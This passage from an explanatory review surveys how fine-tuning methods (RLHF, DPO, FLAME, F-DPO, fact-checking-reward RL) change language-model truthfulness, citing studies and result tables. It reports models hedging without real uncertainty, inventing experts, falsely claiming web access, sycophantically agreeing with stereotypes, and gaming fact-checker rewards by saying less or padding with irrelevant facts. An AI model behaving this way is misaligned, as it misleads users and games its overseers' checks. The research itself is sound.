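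OpenAI's own examples show the habit. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT began "There is no way to accurately predict what will happen" and listed the ball's weight and the pumpkin's material among the unknowns, although the pumpkin would almost certainly be destroyed. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories from unnamed experts, then added that no hard evidence supported them. The caveat was accurate, but the experts and their theories were invented, and the answer omitted the fact that people don't eat socks.

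OpenAI suspects that its contractors caused the hedging. It had told them to reward "epistemic humility", so they may have favoured hedged outputs, and the reward model would have learned that preference. If so, the contractors were rewarding expressions of uncertainty whether or not the model was uncertain. Admissions of ignorance are useful only if they appear mostly on questions the model would get wrong, and the instructions did not require the contractors to check this.

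Human raters still found an improvement. The paper's results discussion calls it "small but significant", although the preprint's introduction says that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The published version says only "more often". The smaller claim is safer. The near-tripling in the table above comes from scores that the test's creators found too high for this model.

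Models that weren't trained on human ratings can hedge too. Evans and colleagues also tested an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it always had a long prompt asking for helpful and honest answers. It answered many questions by saying it wasn't sure but could look the matter up, which was untrue because it had no web access. The researchers counted such answers as false only if they included a specific false claim, such as a quote from a page that didn't exist. A stricter rule would have given the model a lower score for the same answers.

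### Llama 2 and GPT-4

Meta's *Llama 2* paper (2023) reported a similar gain on TruthfulQA. The largest base model gave truthful and informative answers to 50% of questions, and its chat version to 64%. For the smallest model, the figure rose from 33% to 57%. Both chat versions had gone through SFT and RLHF, so the gains reflect the combined effect of the two. A trained language model also scored these answers, and the problem with hedged answers may have affected the results.

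The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described a large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF. In the version of the test it used, the model has to separate facts from appealing false statements, so it can't score well by hedging. But RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of academic and professional exams, which was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% for the trained one.

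The model also lost most of its calibration. In charts reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from about 0.7 percentage points before this training to about 7.4 after it. This made its probabilities a less reliable guide to which answers to trust.

The exam result fits OpenAI's description of InstructGPT. OpenAI said the training process "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had and used less than 2% of the computing power and data of pretraining. That leaves little room for learning new facts, but it may be enough to teach a model that a person asking about a superstition wants to know whether it is true. A base model would instead continue the text as similar web pages usually do.

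### A study that found a fall

In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) found the opposite effect. They trained four fairly small open models, three from the Pythia family and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 pairs of responses from a public dataset of people's preferences between an assistant's replies, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected in 2022. They first applied SFT to each model using the preferred replies, then made two versions of it, one by reinforcement learning with a reward model and one by DPO. They tested the models at every stage.

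Accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA fell by an average of 25% across the models and both methods. This seems to be a relative fall, such as from 40% to 30%, because the paper's other main figures are relative. For example, its 31% improvement on recognizing immoral actions is a drop in the error rate from 56.8% to about 39%. Most of the loss of truthfulness appeared during SFT, before any model was trained on comparisons.

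The paper's explanation of its toxicity results suggests why. Toxicity rose slightly during SFT and fell again during preference training. SFT taught the models to copy all the preferred replies, 5.7% of which were highly toxic. Preference training instead taught them the difference between the preferred and rejected replies, and the preferred ones were less toxic. The same could be true of falsehoods, since a preferred reply was only the better of two and may still have been wrong. Li and colleagues did not count the false statements in the preferred replies, so this is a guess.

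The models also became much more likely to agree with stereotypes about groups of people. When asked whether they agreed, their rate of agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, again mostly during SFT. Li and colleagues attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with whatever the user says. Sycophancy could also lower scores on TruthfulQA, since some of its questions assume a myth is true.

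### Why the results differ

The InstructGPT and Li experiments differ in at least four ways that could affect the sign of the result.

| | InstructGPT | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Examples for SFT | Answers written by people | Replies written by a model and preferred by people |
| Largest model | 175 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
| TruthfulQA task | Write an answer | Choose among four or five answers |
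| Where most of the change appeared | Reinforcement learning | SFT |

It seems most important to measure first how the source of the SFT examples affects accuracy, because Li and colleagues' models lost most of their accuracy while imitating those examples.

OpenAI's contractors wrote their own example answers and could leave out what they knew to be false, whereas Anthropic's raters could only choose from answers a model had already written. Nobody has trained the same base model on both kinds of example and compared the results, which would show whether this difference affects truthfulness.

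Model size probably matters as well. The smallest InstructGPT model also failed to beat its base model in human evaluations, so a loss in small models doesn't contradict a gain in large ones. Li and colleagues did not test larger models, but they expect them to follow the same trend because earlier work did not find larger models to be more trustworthy in these respects.

How much a model can improve depends on the question format. A model that writes its own answer can avoid a falsehood by hedging or saying "I have no comment", but it can't do this when it has to choose an option. A model that had only learned caution would therefore improve on written answers but not on multiple-choice questions. Guessing among four or five options would also score 20–25%, so a weak model's accuracy has little room to fall.

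A model can do better than chance on multiple-choice TruthfulQA by picking the odd one out, because several of the wrong options for a question may be paraphrases of one another. Evans, Chua and Lin (2025), in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, wrote a version with one right and one wrong answer to each question and compared models on both versions. Nearly all the models did better with two options, but their results on the two versions were very similar, so scores on the original version are probably sound.

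The same comparison is evidence against a general fall in accuracy. Base models scored well below chat models with similar scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* concludes that training after pretraining substantially improves truthfulness. The format alone therefore can't explain Li and colleagues' result. But the chat models had gone through SFT, preference training and any other training their developers used. Some developers may also have aimed to improve scores on TruthfulQA or similar questions, which would make the gain weaker evidence about other questions.

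Even within one experiment, the choice of baseline can determine whether a model appears to improve or get worse. InstructGPT made up less content than GPT-3 but more than the SFT model in OpenAI's table. In Li and colleagues' experiment, measuring from the SFT model would have left out most of the fall.

### Following one model through its stages

To isolate the effect of preference training, a developer has to test the model immediately before and after that stage. The developers of Tülu 3, the openly documented model family in Lambert's example about the president, published such scores in 2024. Their smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored as follows on TruthfulQA and on PopQA, a test of short factual questions, many about obscure people and things.

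| | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.8 | 56.1 | 55.0 |
| PopQA | 29.3 | 29.3 | 29.1 |

Preference training with DPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, by more than nine points, but it didn't improve scores on obscure facts. The last stage, reinforcement learning with answers that a program could check, changed little on either test. Hedging can't explain the TruthfulQA gain, because the questions were multiple choice. SFT can't explain it either, because DPO started from the SFT model in the first column.

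Unlike in InstructGPT's evaluation, a language model, GPT-4o, rated most of the answers. It rated them for truthfulness as well as honesty, helpfulness and following instructions. These scores can't show whether people who judged only overall quality would have produced the same gain. They also don't cover long answers, where a model that people rewarded for thoroughness may add false claims along with true ones. Methods such as FLAME address that problem by ranking the training pairs by factual accuracy.

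## Tuning on preference pairs ranked by factual accuracy

In ordinary preference training, evaluators choose the answer they like better, so accuracy matters only as far as it affects their choice. A developer can keep the same training algorithm but rank the answers by the share of their claims that are true. Models trained this way make far fewer false claims on the kind of question they were trained on, and in the best cases they also make more true ones. On other kinds of question, results range from moderate gains to large losses.

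### How to build the pairs

In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) ranked answers by accuracy without human judgements. They trained the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, two of Meta's open models, to write short biographies of well-known people and to answer questions about common medical conditions, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are.

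They began by sampling ten biographies of each person and six answers to each medical question from Llama 1. Sampled answers to the same prompt vary, so some contain more errors than others. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 then split every answer into single claims, as in the FActScore method. In the paper's example, a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma contains the true claim that he was born in Paris and the false claim that he is a flautist.

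Tian and colleagues tried two ways of scoring the claims. In the first, a small fact-checking model compares each claim with Wikipedia, and the answer's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The second needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and Llama 1 answers it 20 times. If the most common answer comes up 17 times, the claim scores 0.85. The original answer's score is the average of its claims' scores.

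The second method assumes that models answer more consistently about things they know. It doesn't check that the most common answer agrees with the claim. If Llama 1 said "cello" 19 times out of 20, the false claim that Ma is a flautist would score 0.95. The questions also have to be precise, because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" could get answers like "basketball" and make the model look unsure about his instrument.

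Finally, the researchers formed every possible pair of answers to each prompt, marked the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and left out ties. Ten biographies per person make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the training set yielded at most 13,320 pairs. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes per biography, so checking these 2,960 biographies by hand would have taken over 400 hours.

### The DPO loss

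The researchers first fine-tuned the base model to imitate all the sampled answers, good and bad, which taught it the format. They then trained it on the pairs with DPO. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, training tries to reduce this loss:

loss = −ln σ(β(g_w − g_l)), where g = ln(p / p₀).

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, p₀ is the probability it gave before DPO began, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its starting point. With a larger β, a smaller shift is enough to lower the loss.

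In an invented example, two biographies, A and B, make ten claims each. Wikipedia supports eight of the claims in A and six of those in B, so A is the preferred answer. Before training, p equals p₀ for both, so both values of g are 0 and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. After some training, A is about 7 times as likely as at the start (g = 2) and B is about one-twentieth as likely (g = −3). With β = 0.1, σ(0.1 × 5) is about 0.62, so the loss falls to about 0.47.

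The loss depends on which answer ranked higher but not by how much, so it would be the same if B had only one correct claim. It also treats each answer as a whole, so training makes A's two false claims more likely along with its eight true ones. Over thousands of pairs this should mostly even out, since false claims appear more often in rejected answers, but it is an imprecise way to teach individual facts. The pairs are also fixed in advance, whereas some reinforcement learning methods check new answers as the model changes.

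The score is the percentage of claims that are correct, so the model could raise it by saying less. The number of correct claims therefore matters too.

### More correct claims or shorter answers

Tian and colleagues counted the claims in answers about people and conditions that were not in the training set. These are the averages per answer for Llama 2, with factual precision in brackets.

| | Biographies: correct / wrong | Medical answers: correct / wrong |
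|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 (74.8%) | 9.6 / 5.5 (63.6%) |
| After SFT, before DPO | 12.2 / 5.2 (70.1%) | 11.8 / 6.8 (63.5%) |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 (89.5%) | 12.5 / 3.5 (78.3%) |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 11.3 / 2.1 (84.6%) | 11.4 / 4.8 (70.4%) |

In the paper's main result, the model trained with Wikipedia rankings had a smaller share of wrong claims than Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with RLHF. The share was 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. On medical questions the model also made about three more correct claims per answer. On biographies it made two fewer correct claims per answer and a quarter fewer claims overall, so some of the improvement there came from saying less, though it lost far fewer correct claims than wrong ones.

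Llama-2-chat is a demanding baseline, but Meta trained it for conversation in general, while the other models in the table were trained on these two tasks. The SFT model shows the effect of the rankings more clearly because DPO started from it. Compared with SFT, biographies after DPO had almost five more correct claims and three fewer wrong ones, so they were both longer and more accurate. Medical answers gained less than one correct claim, but their wrong claims fell by half. The training pairs covered different people and conditions from the test, so the model must have made better use of facts it learned in pretraining.

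Tuning on pairs ranked by confidence cut wrong claims in biographies written by Llama 2 by 60%, but it also removed about one correct claim per biography. When Llama 1 answered medical questions, both correct and wrong claims increased, and the share of claims that were correct rose only from 63.0% to 64.2%.

The gains were also smaller when the researchers applied the method to Llama-2-chat. With rankings based on Wikipedia, wrong claims per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and correct ones rose from 19.0 to 19.9. In medical answers, both counts changed by only about a quarter of a claim. Tuning Llama-2-chat is the more relevant test for developers who want to improve an existing chatbot.

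FActScore both ranked the training pairs and measured the results, so the model might have learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. Tian and colleagues therefore paid people to count the errors in Llama 1's answers using the relevant Wikipedia article. By their count, precision rose from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The biography improvement was about as large as the one measured by FActScore, but the medical improvement was 18 points, compared with 27 points by FActScore, so FActScore overstated the medical improvement.

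The more accurate answers were less pleasant to read. GPT-4 rated the trained model's writing as less conversational than the SFT model's on 31 of 40 prompts for Llama 1 and 21 of 32 for Llama 2. Some biographies had events out of order.

The test also used well-known people, who appear often in even a small model's training data. *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023) tested the same Llama-2-chat model on the 183 people from Min and colleagues' benchmark, who range from very famous to very obscure. The model scored 36.8%, compared with 74.8% in this test, though a different fact-checking model did the scoring.

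### Why ordinary training adds errors

*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) also used those 183 people as its main test. (A different Lin wrote TruthfulQA.) Its goal was a general assistant that stays accurate while following many kinds of instructions, and it first looked for the stage of training at which errors increase.

In a small experiment, giving the base Llama 2 7B model a search tool raised the precision of its biographies from 39% to 55%. But fine-tuning the model on these biographies gave a precision of 35.7%, below the 37.9% it reached after fine-tuning on biographies it had written without the tool. The gap was much larger with DPO. Precision fell to 23.5%, and wrong claims rose to 35 per biography, when the preferred answers came from the model with search and the rejected ones from the model without it. Precision rose to 41.6% when both answers came from the model without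 search and were ranked by FActScore.

This agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding about unfamiliar facts, since the search tool supplied details the model had never learned. For the same reason, answers written by well-informed people can be worse training material than the model's own less accurate answers.

The larger Llama 2 70B showed the same problem in ordinary training. Lin and colleagues trained Meta's base model with SFT on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then with DPO on response pairs that the model itself had ranked by how well they followed the instructions. The table shows average claims per biography at each stage, and for FLAME and Meta's own chat model.

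| Llama 2 70B | Correct | Wrong | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model shown five sample biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% |
| SFT on human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| The same, then DPO for following instructions | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% |
| Llama-2-chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% |

SFT added about 19 claims per biography, of which about 6 were correct. DPO added another 12, of which 3 or 4 were correct. At both stages, roughly 30% of the added claims were true, compared with 53% of the base model's claims. A model can usually generate more claims than its knowledge supports, so rewarding fuller answers lowers precision even while it increases the number of true statements.

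Rewards for following instructions favour longer answers. On AlpacaEval, a set of 805 varied instructions, DPO increased the average answer length from 897 to 1,470 characters. Biographies grew from 1,221 to 1,494. A second model trained only on accuracy rankings wrote slightly shorter biographies than the SFT model, at 1,166 characters. Its precision was higher (47.1%), but it made one fewer correct claim per biography. GPT-4 preferred its AlpacaEval answers to those of the instruction-trained model 41% of the time.

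### What FLAME changed

FLAME first has the model classify each instruction by whether it needs a factual answer. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" does, while a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon does not. For non-factual requests, supervised fine-tuning uses the human-written answers as before. For factual ones, it uses answers the base model generates when prompted with five similar examples, which avoids teaching the model to assert facts it hasn't learned.

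The DPO stage then combines two kinds of preference pairs. One kind rewards following instructions. The other, used only for factual requests, pairs the most and least accurate of four sampled answers, as judged by a fact-checker with access to retrieved text. The researchers discard an accuracy pair if its two answers' scores for following the instruction differ by more than half a point on a five-point scale. This stops the accuracy pairs from rewarding unhelpful answers that happen to contain no errors.

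Compared with ordinary SFT and DPO, FLAME raised precision on biographies by 5.6 percentage points. Changing only the SFT stage raised it by 4.0 points, and changing only the DPO stage raised it by 2.6. On 241 factual requests from AlpacaEval, precision rose from 41.6% to 48.7%, as correct claims per answer rose from 22.9 to 24.1 and wrong ones fell from 34.6 to 25.5. With GPT-4 as judge, FLAME's AlpacaEval answers beat the ordinary model's 51.2% of the time, so the extra accuracy did not make the model less helpful overall.

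These gains are smaller than Tian and colleagues' but more useful for a general assistant, because the model improved without specializing in one task or losing correct content. It also learned to adjust the length of its answers. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actor, the ordinary model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a short one. Both models wrote detailed and mostly correct biographies of Ji Sung, a much better-known actor.

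None of the trained models matched the base model's precision of 53.1% on biographies. Lin and colleagues suspect a general loss of knowledge during training, but FLAME's biographies contained about ten more correct claims and 15 more wrong ones than the base model's. Readers may prefer the longer version if they can check the claims; otherwise, the shorter one would be safer.

The improvement also didn't carry over to multiple-choice TruthfulQA, where the ordinary model and FLAME both answered 30.5% of the questions correctly. Learning which details to leave out of a long answer doesn't seem to help a model much in choosing between a fact and a popular myth.

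### Questions unlike the training ones

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested this problem more widely. They objected that earlier researchers had mostly trained and tested on the same kind of question. They trained each of two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, on about 2,750 pairs of biographies of famous people, ranked by FActScore. They repeated the training with five preference algorithms, including DPO.

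They then tested the models on biographies of 44 other people and on three different tasks. The first was to explain a topic, such as a company, with details like its industry and key person. The second was to answer questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). The third was to give short facts, such as the languages Mila Kunis spoke as a child. The table below shows the results with DPO in percent, with factual precision in the first two columns and accuracy in the next two.

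| | Biographies | Open topics | False premises | Short facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 before tuning | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 | 58.4 |
| Tuned on biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 | 62.8 |
| Tuned on biographies and single claims | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3 before tuning | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 | 78.2 |
| Tuned on biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 | 72.6 |
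| Tuned on biographies and single claims | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 | 76.2 |

The biographies improved by about five points, and both models made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues conclude that accuracy outside biographies rose minimally or fell. This fits the results on short facts, where accuracy fell for both models with all five algorithms. On open topics, precision rose in nine of the ten cases, but by at most four points.

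The results on false premises fit the summary less well. Llama 2 improved by 11 to 21 points with all five algorithms, but Llama 3 got worse by 17 to 36 points with four of them. The paper gives a maximum loss of 8.47%, but that figure matches the largest fall in the average over all four tests, which obscures these much larger losses. Llama 3 had further to fall because it rejected most false premises before the training. Perhaps practice at writing biographies on request made it more likely to accept a prompt's assumptions, though this wouldn't explain why Llama 2 improved.

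Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning that training changed the model too little outside biographies. To test this, they fed each trained model's answers back to the original model token by token and counted how often the original ranked the next token lower than the trained model did. This happened almost three times as often in biographies as in answers on open topics.

Too little training explains why precision on open topics hardly moved, but it can't explain a 27-point fall on false premises, which requires a large change in behaviour. If it were the problem, more training should have helped. But when they trained Llama 2 on more pairs, its accuracy on short facts dropped sharply, and its precision on biographies and open topics soon stopped improving. Pairs with a wider gap in accuracy weren't reliably better either.

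### Training on single claims

Ranking whole answers is a coarse method, so Yuan and colleagues propose also training the model on verdicts about single claims. ChatGPT splits the biographies into claims, and the model being trained repeatedly judges whether each one is true or false. The researchers keep only the claims that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. From each of these, they form a pair with the correct verdict as the preferred answer and the incorrect verdict as the rejected one. They added 2,063 of these pairs to the original biography pairs.

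The average score on the four tests was higher than after training on biographies alone, for both models and every algorithm. The average gain over the untuned models was about 3.4 points, with nearly 6 for Llama 2 and only 1 for Llama 3. Llama 3 trained with DPO still scored two points below the untuned model.

Adding the single claims also slightly lowered the precision of Llama 3's long answers on open topics with all five algorithms. Most of its recovery came from short facts and false premises, which are closer to judging one statement at a time. Some of the gain on false premises may also come from the model calling more things false in general. The test's description suggests that every question has a false premise, in which case a model that objected to everything would do well.

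As a control, the researchers replaced the single claims with trivia questions that the model sometimes got right. The trivia questions usually helped more with short facts but much less with false premises, so the content of the added pairs matters as well as their number.

### Correcting pairs that favour a false answer

Developers who already have a large collection of general preference pairs can correct it instead of building a new one from biographies. Some of its pairs may favour a false answer, like the livelier answer about President Bush with the wrong dates. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduced F-DPO, a method that swaps the preferred and rejected answers in such cases.

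The researchers started from about 80,000 pairs covering general requests, ranked by a mixture of people and models. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, labelled every answer as factual or hallucinated. It was told to count an answer as hallucinated if it was vague, incomplete or impossible to verify, even if it contained no false statement. The researchers also had a model insert two or three errors into correct answers to make additional examples. They then chose a fixed mixture of 45,000 pairs. After swapping the two answers where necessary, only the preferred answer is factual in 20,000 pairs, both are in 15,000, and neither is in 10,000.

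Chaduvula and colleagues don't report how many of the original pairs needed swapping. Readers can't work out the number from the final mixture either, because it includes the artificial errors and the researchers chose its proportions. So it is unclear how often the evaluators behind this dataset preferred a false answer to a true one.

When only the preferred answer is factual, F-DPO also subtracts a constant, usually 100, from the gap g_w − g_l in the loss. Other pairs use the ordinary loss. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, subtracting 100 raises the loss at a gap of 5 from 0.47 to about 9.5. Training then keeps pushing the answers apart at almost full strength until the gap approaches 100, whereas ordinary DPO pushes less as the gap grows.

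The study tested seven open models that were already instruction-tuned. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 10 for factuality, and answers below 5 counted as hallucinations. The table gives the percentage of answers that were hallucinations on held-out prompts from the same dataset and on AlpacaEval.

| | Held-out: before | DPO | F-DPO | AlpacaEval: before | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
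| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 15.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 6.2 | 4.5 |

On the held-out prompts, ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse, while F-DPO improved six. The researchers also tested swapping mislabelled pairs without the new loss on five models. Swapping lowered the rate compared with ordinary DPO, for example from 23.8% to 17.6% for Qwen2 7B. This is direct evidence that some of the harm came from pairs that rewarded the less accurate answer. Changing the loss helped more than swapping in four of the five models, and doing both usually worked best.

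GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training pairs and graded the results, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly. Chaduvula and colleagues compared its grades with human ratings on a sample and found a correlation of 0.8, which is good but leaves room for the same errors in the labels and the grades. The grades also reflect more than factual accuracy. In one printed example, a model that agreed to help break into encrypted communications scored 1 for factuality, with the explanation that the answer promoted illegal conduct. The F-DPO version mostly refused and scored 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucinations may therefore reflect more refusals of harmful requests.

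Most of the benefit disappeared on AlpacaEval. The average rate across the seven models fell from 3.5% to 3.1% after F-DPO, compared with a fall from 22.0% to 11.6% on the held-out prompts. The low starting rates left little room to improve, but Qwen3 8B, which improved the most on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse on AlpacaEval.

The results on multiple-choice TruthfulQA are more encouraging and don't depend on GPT-4o-mini's grading. Qwen2.5 14B answered 50.0% of the questions correctly before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO. The model had to choose an option, so it couldn't improve its score by writing less or refusing. FLAME made no difference on this kind of test, perhaps because its accuracy pairs mainly taught the model to leave doubtful details out of long answers, while F-DPO's pairs more often contrasted a true answer with a false one. The F-DPO researchers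 ran the TruthfulQA test on only one of their seven models, which was the largest and had the lowest hallucination rate after F-DPO.

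## Reinforcement learning with automatic fact-checking rewards

FLAME and F-DPO train on fixed pairs of answers, so they may miss errors that the model only starts making during training. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and a checker scores each one. Models trained this way have made far fewer false claims, and in one experiment they also made more true ones. But the checker scores thousands of answers, which gives the model many chances to learn to score well without becoming more accurate.

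### One round of training

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that compares several answers to the same question. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used it at Meta to train Llama 3.1 8B, a small chat model. One round works like this:

1. The model writes four answers to a question, each after a stretch of written reasoning.
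2. A checker called VeriScore splits each answer into claims and searches Google for evidence on each claim.
3. A larger language model decides whether the evidence supports each claim.
4. A formula turns the counts into a reward. Subtracting the average reward of the four answers gives each answer's advantage.
5. The algorithm makes the text of answers with a positive advantage more likely and the text of the others less likely.

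In the main experiment, the reward was F/(T + 1), where F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. An answer got another 0.1 if a language model judged it better than the original model's answer. Here is an invented group of four answers with 24 claims each:

| Answer | Supported claims | F/(T + 1) | Better than the original? | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
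| A | 20 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| B | 12 | 0.48 | Yes | 0.58 | −0.02 |
| C | 16 | 0.64 | No | 0.64 | +0.04 |
| D | 7 | 0.28 | No | 0.28 | −0.32 |

The update mostly makes A more likely and D less likely. As in DPO, A's unsupported claims also become more likely, but the checker will penalize them again if the model repeats them in later rounds. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

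Fact-checking has to be fast to be used as a reward in reinforcement learning. The original VeriScore took about two minutes to check each answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to under five seconds by checking claims in parallel, with 32 graphics processors dedicated to the checker.

### Precision, detail and relevance

The full reward has three parts:

reward = F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μW,

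where W is 1 if the answer beats the original model's and 0 otherwise, and λ and μ set the weights. The second term rewards detail, because a model could otherwise get high precision by stating a few safe facts. The third guards against irrelevance. When the researchers asked an early version who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney and then gave a large number of correct facts about immigration law.

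The researchers had Llama 4 write 7,000 training questions. They used 3,000 for supervised fine-tuning of the model on its own most precise answers and the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning. The table shows averages over six sets of questions that call for long answers. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each answer with the original model's.

| | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred to original |
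|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | – | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| RL: precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| RL: precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| RL: precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| RL: all three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| RL: all three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

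The paper's main result comes from the model trained for precision and relevance, with the weight on detail set to zero. This model made about five more supported claims per answer than the original and 11 fewer unsupported ones, so its accuracy didn't improve only because it said less.

DPO reached almost the same precision, but GPT-4o usually preferred the original model's answers to the DPO model's. Some of that difference comes from what each method rewarded, since the researchers ranked the DPO pairs by precision alone. Reinforcement learning for precision alone is a fairer comparison, and it beat DPO by about two points of precision, four supported claims and six points of preference.

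The model gave more detail even when it was rewarded only for precision. The "+1" in the formula, which the researchers added to avoid dividing by zero, may explain this. An answer with only one claim scores 0.5 if the claim is correct, while an answer with 20 claims, all correct, scores 0.95.

### An all-or-nothing reward

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. A language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole answer with passages from the web. The answer scores 0 if the passages contradict anything in it and 1 otherwise, so adding true statements to an answer that contains an error doesn't raise its score. They trained two of Alibaba's open reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, on real chatbot users' requests for factual information. To save time, they collected up to ten web pages per request in advance, and the checker searched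 only those.

An invented detail passes this check if none of the pages contradicts it, and "I don't know" also passes. The reward also favours short answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and the checker catches every error, an answer with 10 claims passes 60% of the time and one with 40 claims only 13% of the time. The penalty for diverging from the original model has to offset this. In a test with a weak penalty, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented that.

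The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B. The long answers are biographies and descriptions of other subjects, and GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Higher is better only in the AlpacaEval column, which measures general answer quality.

| | Wrong claims in long answers | Wrong answers, PopQA | Wrong answers, GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 61.9 | 71.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 |
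| DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy | 53.4 | 65.2 | 49.1 | 53.0 |
| RL for overall quality | 65.4 | 68.8 | 48.0 | 55.0 |
| RL for VeriScore | 40.6 | 43.6 | 41.1 | 42.2 |
| RL with the all-or-nothing reward | 37.5 | 26.8 | 28.3 | 53.9 |

The abstract reports 44.4% fewer incorrect answers on PopQA and 21.7% fewer on GPQA, but these are differences in percentage points. The relative reductions are 62% and 43%.

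In biographies, the number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, almost entirely because the model made fewer incorrect claims. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

On short questions, the improvement came from declining to answer. After training, the model declined 55% of PopQA questions and 28% of GPQA questions. The published figures imply that its share of right answers on PopQA fell from about 20% to 18%. Declining the same number of questions at random would have cut that share to about 10%, so the model had learned to decline mainly questions it would have got wrong. When the researchers made it answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, which suggests that it had neither gained nor lost much knowledge.

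Training for overall quality, with another language model as judge, increased wrong claims in long answers. In the paper's example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale. *HARPO* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Huawei, found a larger effect in summaries. When Qwen3-4B was trained only to win comparisons of writing quality, the share of its summaries with unsupported content rose from 7.3% to 24.3%. The same kind of training that makes a model more accurate when it rewards facts can therefore make it less accurate when it rewards answers that a judge rates highly.

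The all-or-nothing reward also did better than the VeriScore baseline, which lowered the AlpacaEval score by 12 points. But as described, that baseline rewarded only the share of supported claims. It lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had added to prevent such a loss, so the result doesn't show that the all-or-nothing reward is better than their full method.

### Probes of the model's internal activity

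In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the AI company Goodfire reduced the cost of checking by using probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity as it processes text. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, with web search to label claims in long answers by Gemma 3 12B, a smaller Google model. They then trained one probe to locate claims and another to predict from Gemma's activity whether Gemini would label a claim as a hallucination.

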